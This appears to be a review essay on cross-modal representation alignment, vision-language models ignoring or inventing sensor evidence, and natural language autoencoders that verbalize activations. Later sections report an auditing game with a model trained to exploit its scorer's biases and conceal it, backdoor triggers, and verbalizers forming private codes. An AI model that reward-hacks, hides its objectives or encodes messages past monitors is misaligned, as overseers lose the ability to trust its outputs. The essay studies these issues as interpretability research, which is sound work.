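
Two networks can hold the same information even when their nearest neighbours differ. Suppose two networks each represent a motor by its heat and its tremor, but one multiplies heat by ten and the other multiplies tremor by ten. Compared with a reference motor, motor Q has one more unit of heat and three more of tremor, and motor R has three more of heat and one more of tremor. In the network that multiplies heat, Q is √(10² + 3²) ≈ 10.4 from the reference and R is √(30² + 1²) ≈ 30.0, so Q is nearer. In the network that multiplies tremor, the distances are reversed and R is nearer. The overlap at k = 1 for the reference motor is therefore zero, but anyone who knows the two multipliers can convert one representation exactly into the other.

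Shi and colleagues show that such stretching can arise by accident. They studied a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Stretching its internal representation doesn't change the output if the last step undoes the stretch, so the random starting point partly determines which representation the network learns. With plain training, none of 48 pairs of runs met their standard for agreement on neighbours or on distances, however much data the runs had. A routine penalty on large weights fixed this once each run had at least 4,096 examples. More realistic image networks did better than predicted, and all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours after training on 250,000 images, even without the penalty.

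A more direct test of translation is to move something from one network into another and see whether it still works. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, did this with directions in a network's activations. For each word, they calculated the direction that most increases a network's tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a single rotation from one network's directions to another's using some of the words, and tested it on others.

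In one experiment, researchers took the "elephant" direction from a language model trained only on text, subtracted the "dog" direction, and rotated the result. They then added it to the internal representation of one half of a picture of two dogs in Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. Over many such swaps, Qwen3-VL reported the new object only in that half 92% of the time. However, Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, which might have created the match.

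Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never received text. A rotated direction from a language model still made the right category more likely, but its effect was only 23% as large as that of the classifier's own direction. When they went from classifier to language model instead, the figure was 20%. About two-thirds of the increase went to closely related categories. The intended category rose more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, against 29% expected by chance. So the rotation carried over something like "some kind of dog" fairly well, but the particular breed much less reliably.

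The classifiers had learned without text, but people had chosen their 1,000 categories and labelled the training images. Vision models trained without such labels did not appear to match language models in this test, although their activations do resemble those of language models. Some of the agreement may therefore come from human categories rather than from the world alone.

### Beyond photographs and captions

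Most of the evidence comes from networks trained on photographs and captions, and these networks could agree because they have learned the same human habits. People photograph what interests them, with cameras designed for human eyes, and write captions that mention what other people would notice. Huh and colleagues also suggest that researchers may favour designs that imitate human reasoning, which would push AI systems towards human-like representations.

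Few studies have tested other inputs. Koepke and colleagues compared text with video and with sound, using 100,000 examples of each. As with photographs, agreement on broad groups stayed stable while agreement on close neighbours fell. More capable language models matched sound no better than weaker ones, perhaps because the sound captions were brief. Koepke and colleagues also cite 2025 work in which encoders for three-dimensional shapes matched text less well than usual unless researchers first selected suitable parts of the representations. Radar data, which arrive as points in space, may present a similar difficulty.

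Scientific data come closer to a sense that people lack. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take in the positions of atoms, others strings of letters that encode a molecule or protein, and others ordinary language. The study found "significantly aligned" representations across these inputs. This is encouraging for the optimists because nobody can see the arrangement of atoms in a protein. But atomic coordinates and chemical formulas are notations that scientists devised for the same objects, and these notations lack much of the noise and ambiguity of a raw sensor signal.

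*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) tests whether episodes that a model treats as similar, based on images and text, are also ones in which a robot's arm moved in similar ways. Models with closer agreement succeeded at more tasks, and the relationship weakened when the movements came from a mismatched robot body. This suggests that a match between a system's inputs and its movements is useful, but it does not show that a network trained on movement or touch alone would develop the same concepts as one trained on text.

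A brief search found no comparable tests on thermal, radar or touch data. Existing systems that answer questions about such data cannot easily substitute for those tests, because developers trained them on sensor readings paired with sentences, which would build in some of the agreement. A clean test would need an encoder trained on thermal data alone. Heat may be one of the easier cases, because a hot bearing has an outline that an ordinary camera also records, and engineers often write about hot bearings. A tremor that lasts a few hundred microseconds leaves no trace in most photographs or written reports, so a network trained on those would contain little or nothing that matches the tremor's representation.

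## Whether systems say what their sensors pick up

A system that combines a thermal network with a language model may leave a hot bearing out of its report, even if both have formed a concept of "hot bearing". Researchers can look for such omissions by probing the system's activations and comparing what they find with its answer. Most of these experiments use ordinary photographs, because anyone can check the answer by looking at the photograph.

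### Wrong answers despite the right evidence

A vision-language model that calls a red traffic light green may have failed to encode the colour, or encoded it but not used it. Both failures produce the same answer, but a better encoder would help only with the first. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how common each failure is. They asked two models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs.

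Their probe uses the model's own vocabulary. The last step of a language model turns an activation into a ranking of all the words that could come next. Veikherman and colleagues applied this step to the activations for each patch of the picture, at every layer of the language model, and compared the rank of the correct answer with the ranks of the alternatives:

score = (number of alternatives ranked below the correct word) ÷ (number of alternatives)

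Suppose that for a patch showing a yellow car, "green" ranks 25th, "yellow" 40th, "red" 900th and "blue" 1,200th. Two of the three alternatives rank below "yellow", so its score is 0.67. A small classifier combines the scores from all the layers to determine whether evidence for "yellow" is present. Another tests whether the activations distinguish the car from the rest of the picture. The wording of the question cannot reveal the colour, because the patches come before the question in the model's input and their activations depend only on what precedes them.

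Together, the probes reached an area under the curve of 95% for LLaVA and 91% for Qwen. They detected evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

The probes also make mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues worked out a lower bound. Of every 1,000 errors by LLaVA, the probes found evidence in 844 and none in 156. Let u be the number of errors in which the evidence really was missing, and suppose that the probes correctly find nothing in a share s of those. Then s × u cannot be more than 156, so

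u ≤ 156 / s

Nobody knows in which errors the evidence was missing, so nobody can directly measure how often the probes find nothing in those cases. The researchers instead added noise to the object in each picture and measured how often the probes then found nothing. Their results imply a share of about 0.69, which means the evidence was missing in at most about 225 of LLaVA's errors. At least 77.5% of LLaVA's errors were therefore failures to use evidence that was there. For Qwen, the share was at least 61.0%.

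This substitution is meant to be cautious, because the noise only partly hides the object and the probes should find nothing even more often when the evidence is completely absent. That might not hold if the probes rely on associations. Suppose a photograph shows a banana in light so poor that the encoder does not register its colour. The probe may still find "yellow" in the patches because they represent a banana, and wrongly count the colour as encoded. Noise that hid the banana would also remove this clue, so the test with noise would not reveal the mistake, and the true share could be below the bound.

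The researchers also tried to correct the errors by increasing the language model's attention to the object, so that this part of the picture had more weight in the answer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three-quarters of the errors expected to be correctable remained, even though the researchers had supplied the object's location.

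Every correct answer in this experiment was an ordinary English word that the model could already produce, so a lack of vocabulary did not cause these errors. However, the method cannot find information that no word describes. If a model's activations distinguished two unnamed kinds of tremor, the probe, which ranks vocabulary entries, would have no entry for either kind.

### How far the information gets

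The information that Veikherman and colleagues found had already passed through the encoder and the connector, because their probes used activations inside the language model. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, looked at an earlier point, the output of the image encoder. The experiment blurred the part of a picture that mattered for a question and measured how much the model's output changed:

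sensitivity = KL(output for the original picture ‖ output for the blurred picture)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the model gives each possible next word the same probability in both cases, and it grows as the probabilities differ more. Zhang tested six models on three sets of questions. Depending on the model and the set, sensitivity was below 0.05 for 40% to 97% of the questions. Blurring the whole picture usually changed the output, so the models did not ignore pictures altogether. In a test on Qwen3-VL, sensitivity stayed below 0.05 in only 6% of cases when the whole picture was blurred.

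Zhang next selected 83 cases in which Qwen3-VL's output had barely changed and trained probes on the encoders of all six models. The probes distinguished blurred pictures from originals 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet blurring changed each model's most probable next word in only 2% to 11% of the cases.

The figures are low largely because of how the cases were chosen. They were selected because Qwen3-VL's output had not changed, so it could hardly change when measured, and the six models tend to be insensitive to the same pictures. The 2% to 11% is therefore not an estimate of how often models respond to altered pictures in general. Zhang also subtracts this rate from the probes' accuracy and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 between encoder and answer. This overstates the loss, because a probe that guessed would score 0.5 and produce a gap of 0.5 if the answers never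 changed.

The probes detected the blur, not the answer to the question. A blurred dog may still be recognizable, so a model asked whether there is a dog should give the same answer. On one set of questions, Qwen3-VL got 10.5% wrong in the least sensitive fifth of cases and none in the most sensitive fifth. On another set, the most sensitive fifth had more errors than the least sensitive, 25% against 15%. An answer that does not respond to the picture is therefore not necessarily wrong. But Zhang also shows cases in which three models gave the same kind of wrong answer with a probability above 99%, and blurring the relevant object made almost no difference. An engineer who relied on the system's confidence would have no warning of such errors.

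In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) edited pictures so that the correct answer to a question about them changed. In one pair, the original shows an ordinary ostrich, the edited version shows one with three legs, and the question for both is how many legs the animal has. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right count for 138 of 197 original pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same number for the edited picture.

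The researchers trained a probe at every layer to find the count in the activation at the end of the question, just before the model starts to answer. In 49.8% of the failures where the model gave the familiar number, a reliable probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability of more than one half, compared with 62.5% for a larger model of the same family. Later layers increasingly favoured the familiar number. Each probe was itself a small network, so it may have done some of the counting, but the activation contained the information it needed.

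Zhou and colleagues also tested which layers affected the 3B model's answer. They ran the model on an original picture and replaced one layer's activation at the end of the question with the activation from the edited picture. In the early and middle layers, this barely moved the output from "two" towards "three". The effect more than tripled at layer 27, mostly because of that layer's attention step, and stayed large in later layers. They ran this test on only one model, though they found a similar late link between activations and answers in two others.

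Retraining could fix many of these errors. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 3B model on edited pictures, then moved the retrained layers into the original language model a group at a time. Accuracy on the pictures they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2% as they replaced more layers. Since these layers were in the language model, the improvement suggests that the encoder had already supplied much of what the model needed to count the legs.

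A system that monitors motors could make the same kind of mistake, which would be dangerous if it were used to detect faults. If most motors it has encountered run at a certain temperature, it might report that temperature for an overheating motor even though its activations represent the heat.

### Descriptions of pictures that nobody supplied

A system may be able to answer a question about a picture without using the picture. Zhou and colleagues blurred pictures in seven stages until the outlines of objects disappeared. On one benchmark, about half of the answers never changed, and more than 90% of those were correct. Some of the unchanged answers may have been justified, since a little visual evidence could survive most of the blurring stages, but others probably came from what usually goes with such a question.

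In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models questions about pictures without attaching the pictures. The questions covered 20 categories, including medical images, scientific figures and everyday scenes. An answer counted as a mirage if it described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the picture was missing.

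The models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions of a kind common in evaluations, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The answers included details such as car number plates and expiry dates. Some newer versions of a model produced mirages more often than older ones.

Some of the invented details could be harmful. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, again without supplying an image. It sometimes replied that the image was normal or that it could not make a diagnosis, but overall it more often diagnosed disease, including heart attacks and skin cancer. A patient whose photograph failed to upload might therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

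Such descriptions can accompany correct answers. Four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks when they received no images. Some of that accuracy is expected, because guessing produces some correct answers on multiple-choice questions. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays without showing it the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every large model they compared it with and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The questions evidently contained clues to the answers. A high score on questions about sensor data is therefore weak evidence that a system used the data, unless somebody repeats the test without it.

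The wording of the request also affects how well a model answers without an image. GPT-5.1 did worse when told that there was no image and asked to guess than when allowed to proceed as if there were one. A test that asks a model to guess can therefore underestimate how many questions it could answer without seeing the image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the instruction to guess makes the model more conservative.

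Software can detect a disconnected camera by checking whether a picture has arrived. It is harder to tell whether a system used a picture that did arrive. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the activations of two models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They compared each model's answers to the same question with and without the picture. They labelled the answer with the picture "mirage-like" if the two answers agreed and used similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said that it could not answer without the picture.

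The researchers had another model rephrase each question four times so that the probes could not rely on the question's subject. With the same picture, one wording sometimes led to a mirage-like answer and another did not. Simple probes separated the two kinds of answer with 72% accuracy in Ovis and 61% in Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. Probes that used the difference between two matched examples reached 92% and 77%. An engineer would not normally have such a matched pair, so the lower figures are a better guide to how well a warning system based on these probes could work.

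The labels are also only indirect evidence of whether a model used the picture. A model might correctly infer from the question that a bearing is worn, then confirm this from the picture. Its two answers would agree, so the method would label the second mirage-like even though the model had used the picture. For this reason, Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their labels as a proxy.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that a model may produce a mirage either by inferring the answer from the text alone or by forming an internal representation of a picture that does not exist and describing that. Removing clues from the questions would help prevent the first kind of mirage but not the second. The probes worked best on medical questions with few textual clues, which supports this distinction, but the researchers did not test it by changing the activations, so it remains a hypothesis. If it is right,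 in some mirages the system accurately reports what it represents internally but misreports what its sensors received.

### Questions about heat

Vision-language models work best on photographs. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tests 25 models with a new set of about 55,000 questions on thermal images. The easiest questions ask whether an image is thermal. Others ask how many people are in the image, what the temperature scale at its edge shows, which of two people has the warmer forehead, and how hot a marked point is.

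Most recent models could recognize a thermal image and read the scale, but a few made odd mistakes. One 8-billion-parameter model often misplaced the decimal point, reading 33.5 as 335, and another sometimes added 200 to the true value. Models that misread the scale also tended to do badly at estimating temperatures.

Comparing two people was much harder. Guessing would score 50%, and most of the openly available models scored between 37% and 61%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74% and people scored 84%. Some models gave the usual answer, as the model in the ostrich experiment did. When asked for the temperature of part of a body, they sometimes answered 37 °C regardless of the image.

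A system can score well by giving a plausible answer instead of reading its sensor. ChartGemma, a small model designed to read charts, did no better than chance at telling thermal images from ordinary ones. Yet when Shrivastava and colleagues asked it for the temperature of body parts photographed from two feet away, its average error was only 1.20 °C, about the same as people's 1.23 °C. Skin temperature varies so little that giving the same plausible number every time would be nearly right. The score would be much less reassuring for a bearing, which can be 40 °C or 90 °C, because a constant answer could be far off.

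*ThermEval* is also a limited test of a thermal sense because the models received coloured pictures of heat, not the temperature of each pixel. A system connected directly to the camera could look up the temperature of a marked point instead of estimating it from a colour. A wrong answer about that temperature shows that a model cannot interpret the picture, but not that the heat data were missing or that English could not express them.

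### Questions about event-camera recordings

Converting an event camera's recordings into pictures can lose information before any model receives it. EventBench tests models on recordings from these cameras, and a 2026 challenge used 2,084 of its questions. A mostly untrained system built by Mobin and colleagues scored 62% overall. It scored 77% on questions about cause and effect, 66% on detailed questions about a scene, 55% on hand gestures and only 35% on reading text. For recognizing actions, the team used a model already trained on event data, which scored 80%.

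They later found a likely reason for the poor reading. Their software shrank each recording of text from 1,280 by 720 pixels to 256 by 256. It was supposed to crop away the empty background first, but a few stray events near the edges almost always made it keep the whole frame. This reduced the letters to a fifth of their original width, and a better language model could not have restored strokes lost in the resizing.

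The best of the 27 entries scored 90.69%, so the recordings contain enough information to answer most of the questions. However, most of the recordings for the detailed and causal questions were ordinary videos that a simulator had converted into events, and the files lack the exact time of each event. A perfect score would show that a system could describe a wave of the hand, but not that it could describe a pattern lasting a few microseconds.

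### What training changes

A model may fail on thermal images because its training included too few of them. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on questions about thermal images. The table compares the fine-tuned model with Gemini 3 Pro as released and with people.

| Task | Qwen2.5-VL before | Qwen2.5-VL after | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error at a marked point | 2.88 °C | 1.55 °C | 1.86 °C | 2.73 °C |
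| Average error for a body part | 2.14 °C | 1.03 °C | 1.47 °C | 2.04 °C |
| Ranking one person's body parts by heat | 32% | 56% | 61% | 54% |
| Comparing two people | 44% | 58% | 74% | 84% |

Training nearly halved the error in estimating temperature at a marked point, and Gemini 3 Pro beat people even though the researchers had not fine-tuned it. Much of the early failure at reading temperatures therefore came from unfamiliarity, which newer models have partly overcome. The paper's conclusion that current models consistently fail at estimating temperature is too harsh for the best ones. Explaining what thermal images are raised Qwen's accuracy at recognizing them from 71% to 96% on one set, but had small or inconsistent effects on temperature questions.

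The clearest failure remaining after training was in comparing the temperature of the same body part on two people. The fine-tuned model did only slightly better than chance, although it could estimate the temperature of a single body part to within about a degree. It may have had trouble finding the same part on both bodies, or the two temperatures may often have differed by less than its usual error. Gemini 3 Pro scored better, which suggests that a more capable model can do some of what this training did not teach. One fine-tuned model is too little evidence to conclude that training could not teach the rest.

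In Thermo-VL, training helped most with questions that needed both a colour picture and a thermal one. Thushara and colleagues added a thermal encoder to an existing vision-language model, Molmo, and left Molmo's colour encoder and language model unchanged. On yes-or-no questions that needed both pictures, accuracy rose from 75.79% to 88.96%. On yes-or-no questions about thermal images alone, it rose only from 81.20% to 82.23%, and an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL scored higher, at 86.31%.

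Much of this gain comes from a new component between the encoders and the language model, which uses the question to select which thermal information to add to the colour information. Without guidance from the question, accuracy on the combined questions fell to 82.34%. As in the experiments on colour and counting, processing after encoding made a large difference to accuracy. Thermo-VL also outperformed Molmo on a benchmark written by other researchers, scoring 69.15% to Molmo's 60.84%.

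UniSense, the system that handles eight kinds of sensor data, shows how much training can help with less familiar senses. Xiong and colleagues trained it in two stages. They first used captions to train the components that convert sensor data for the language model, leaving the model itself unchanged. They then added small modules inside the language model, with a separate group for each sense. Each stage improved UniSense's results on every benchmark in their comparison.

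| Test | Best general model compared | Best specialized model | UniSense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about thermal images, after fine-tuning | 48.5% | 79.0% | 89.9% |
| Recognizing people's actions by radar | 24.0% | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Comparing the properties of objects by touch | 38.1% | 57.3% | 61.9% |
| Identifying smells | not given | 57.9% | 74.5% |

Comparing UniSense with the general models in the table may overstate the effect of training, because some of those models date from 2023. The comparison with specialized models is more informative, since they were also trained on the sense in question. UniSense did not beat them on every task. On another touch task, it scored 53.3%, while the specialized model UniTac-7B scored 64.6%.

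UniSense also fails to recognize about a third of the actions in its radar test. The test recordings came from surroundings that were not in the training data, so the system may have made errors because it had learned features of particular rooms along with the movements. The radar points may also be too sparse to distinguish some actions, in which case more training would not help. Or the encoder may capture the distinction but the language model fails to use it, as happened with the three-legged ostrich.

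The published scores cannot separate these explanations, because they measure only the final answers. To tell them apart, someone would have to train probes on UniSense's activations and check whether the probes could recognize the actions that the system named wrongly. Outside researchers usually lack access to the activations of the leading commercial systems, so the estimates of how much encoded information goes unused come from smaller, openly available models. Those models were tested on photographs, and the estimates may not hold for radar or for the strongest current models. In all these tests, the answers were things that people can already name, such as "waving" or "warmer", so a missing word cannot explain the remaining errors.

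## Whether internal representations can be read out in words

A probe can detect that a model's activations represent an ostrich's third leg, but only if a researcher thinks to test for the number of legs. If a model has a sense that people lack, researchers may not know which distinctions to test for. A verbalizer, which describes another network's activations in words, does not need a list of questions, but it is hard to tell whether its descriptions are faithful to those activations.

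### From activation to text and back

People who train a verbalizer have no correct descriptions to train it on, because nobody knows everything an activation contains. Researchers trained earlier verbalizers on questions whose answers they could look up in the text the model had read. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, in which a description counts as good if another model can rebuild the activation from it. The method uses three copies of the same language model (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

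1. The target model, which stays frozen, reads a passage of text. The researchers record its activation h at one word, about two-thirds of the way through its layers.
2. The verbalizer receives h in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description of four or five short snippets.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
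4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error.

The error is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers, averaged over many activations:

error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

This formula does not require the description to be true, or even to be in English. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. They also penalize the verbalizer for moving too far from the style of those summaries.

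### What the reconstruction score measures

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. After training on summaries written by Claude, the models scored between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions also became more informative, though not always by much. When another model classified a passage using only the description of an activation from Claude Opus 4.6, its accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

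A score of 0.7 means that the text recovers 70% of the activation's variance, which may not be 70% of what matters. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one for a motor's heat, with a variance of 9, and one for its tremor, with a variance of 1. A description that gives the heat exactly but omits the tremor scores 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. One that gives only the tremor exactly scores 0.1, even if the tremor is the only sign that the motor is about to fail.

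The unexplained 20% to 40% could therefore be noise, detail too fine to state briefly, or something important. Some of it may even be in the text, if the reconstructor failed to use it. Conversely, a large share of the variance may have little effect on what a network does. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how the language model GPT-2 chooses between two names to complete a sentence. Fifteen features that responded to particular names accounted for 31% of the variance in the activations, but with all fifteen switched off, the model still chose correctly on 98% of test sentences. This was one experiment on a small, old model.

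A network may also hold information it cannot express in language at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to name its trigger even when other methods can detect it. They call this concern speculative and say it has not so far hindered their use of the method.

### Editing a description to change a rhyme

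If a description captures something the target model uses, changing the description should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the line break, the verbalizer's description of Opus 4.6 suggested the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then added the difference between the two to the model's real activation at the line break.

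The edit worked about half the time. When strong enough, it eliminated "rabbit" as the rhyme and made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings, but some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the activation instead of adding a difference to it, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. In an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, replacing the activation at the layer where earlier work had located the planning consistently produced "mouse". The plan in Opus 4.6 may have more influence at a different layer or be spread over several words.

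The edit may merely have made the word "mouse" more likely, but a second experiment is harder to explain that way. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased odd answers more effectively than a random change to the activation, even though neither word mentions odd numbers. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

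The descriptions also led to a finding that people could check without a verbalizer. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model switched to it, as though the model had classed the user as not really an English speaker. This clue led the researchers to training examples with the question translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

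### True themes and invented details

The descriptions also contain made-up claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description wrongly stated that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Claims about a passage's theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more often true than isolated ones. For this reason, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, advises reading the descriptions for their themes and checking findings by other methods.

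Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat during training. Training might be expected to reduce it, because removing a true claim from a description harms the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three openly available models and found that the rate rose. They also tested four autoencoders released by Anthropic. In one test, another model had to pick the true continuation of a passage from ten candidates, using only the description, so guessing would score 10%.

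| Target model | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can evidently be useful even when most of its claims lack support. In one case, the passage gave the real name of a singer, Jonn Hart, and the description included three different invented names. A reader could tell that the passage was about somebody's real name, but not what the name was. A description of a thermal network might similarly give the left bearing's temperature as 71 °C when the activation held little more than the information that something is hot.

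The percentages in the last column probably overstate the problem. A claim counted as supported only if the passage stated or implied it, so a correct claim about what the model expected to come next could count as unsupported. The rise during training is also hard to interpret. Lek and colleagues combined unsupported claims and writing defects into one index, which correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78 to 0.96. But any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly, and Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction necessarily increases confabulation. Their results may differ from Anthropic's flat rate because the studies used different models and judged claims differently.

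### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is the test itself, because a description can score well by identifying an activation without correctly explaining what it does. Their example is a description in two parts. The first is that a state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", which may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right activation. The second is that the model has decided to break bad news gently, which is meant to explain what the state does. If the second part were replaced with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

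*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier, closely related verbalizer by Chalnev. The right activation could be identified from the verbalizer's description 95.7% of the time among 1,000 candidates, but simple probes classified the same activations better than the verbalizer did. Chalnev took the high figure mostly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

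Šekrst and Geld accept that editing "reward" to "penalty" changed what Opus 4.6 did, but point out that the evidence came from watching the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. The change in behaviour also doesn't show what the edited state is. It might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and each could respond to the edit in the same way.

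Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never claimed that a good score proves a description true, and they backed each case study with other evidence. The practical disagreement is about cases without such evidence. People would most like to use a verbalizer on a model that might be hiding its objectives, where they have no record of the true objective to compare with. Šekrst and Geld suggest separating claims that identify a state from claims about what it does, and testing a sample of the latter by editing them and observing the model. A system that watches motors would need both kinds of check. An engineer can test "the bearing is hot" with a thermometer, but testing "the system is treating this tremor as wear" requires intervening in the network.

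### How far the score depends on single claims

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much individual claims contribute to the score of the autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The test replaces one specific claim in a description with a false one and checks whether the reconstruction gets worse. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a noticeable difference (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the threshold). Yet the reconstructions scored well overall, at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

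The 2% is a lower bound, because the reconstructor reacts weakly even to some information that is in the activation. When a topic was known to be there, a similar test detected it only 28% of the time. If single claims were detected at the same rate, the true share would be about 2.1 ÷ 0.28 = 7.5%, which is still small. Paraphrasing a description did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking the content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend on the description's general meaning.

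Probes recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as accurately as the gist, so many details were probably missing from them. This may explain why the verbalizer invented some. A faithful verbalizer would have left the missing details out, but the training did not encourage this, since it did not penalize harmless inventions.

Dingeto found a different failure in a small artificial setting, where every text followed a template and the truth of each claim was known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. For example, the verbalizer might write "red" whenever the activation represented blue, and the reconstructor would learn to turn "red" back into blue. Switching to a second reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's descriptions exposed the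 codes, because the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which counts against codes that depend on exact wording or order. It is weaker evidence against codes that use one word to mean another. If "red" stood for blue, the French translation would say "rouge", and the reconstructor could probably still decode it as blue.

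### What the input already gives away

Even a true description may reveal nothing about the network if it only repeats what the network has read. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this on two older verbalizers in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* The verbalizers had to answer factual questions from activations, such as naming a country's currency when the target model had read about the country. The researchers compared them with the same kind of language model given the original text but no activations.

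For Llama 3.1, the better verbalizer answered 64% of questions correctly on average, the same as the model that was given only the text. For Ministral, the verbalizer scored 61% and the text-only model 68%. Li and colleagues also found that verbalizers fabricated answers using information the target model lacked, so a user asking about the target model's knowledge could get information from the verbalizer instead.

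The objection also applies to much of the evidence for natural language autoencoders, which this study did not test because they came later. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all their tests of informativeness. An auditing game provides better evidence. Developers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it did so. According to Anthropic, an AI auditor with the verbalizer discovered this hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the training data that had created it. Auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

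However, this verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about the scoring biases and might have been repeating what it learned in training. Verbalizers trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the general idea of exploiting the scoring system, which suggests that the activations contributed. If the idea had come only from the verbalizer's training, the choice of layer should have mattered less.

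A description that only repeated the input could still be valuable if the input came from a sensor that people lack. An engineer cannot read a stream of brightness changes timed in microseconds the way a researcher can read the text given to a language model. An accurate description of the stream would therefore help her a great deal, even if it revealed nothing about how the network reasons.

### Attempts to make the descriptions more accurate

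Lek and colleagues argue that the usual score gives no credit for some true information. For example, an activation might point right, left, up or down with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But right and left average to zero, as do all four directions together, so the reconstructor's best single guess stays the same and the verbalizer's score doesn't improve.

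Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the description and has it remove the blur. If the blurred copy lies about halfway between right and up, the word "horizontal" is enough to tell which of the two is correct, so it earns a reward. In tests on three models, the descriptions were about as informative as those from ordinary training, with less confabulation and fewer writing defects. The method still rewards descriptions that help predict the activation, whether or not they are true, so it too can favour unsupported wording, as Lek and colleagues acknowledge.

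In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to rebuild the original text from an activation. A separate model then answers questions using only the rebuilt text, so a person can see where an error came from. Training favours rebuilt texts that preserve the original's gist, details, names and numbers. The method beat the best earlier verbalizer in the comparison by up to 17.1 percentage points on gist and 9.3 on detail, but the comparison did not include natural language autoencoders.

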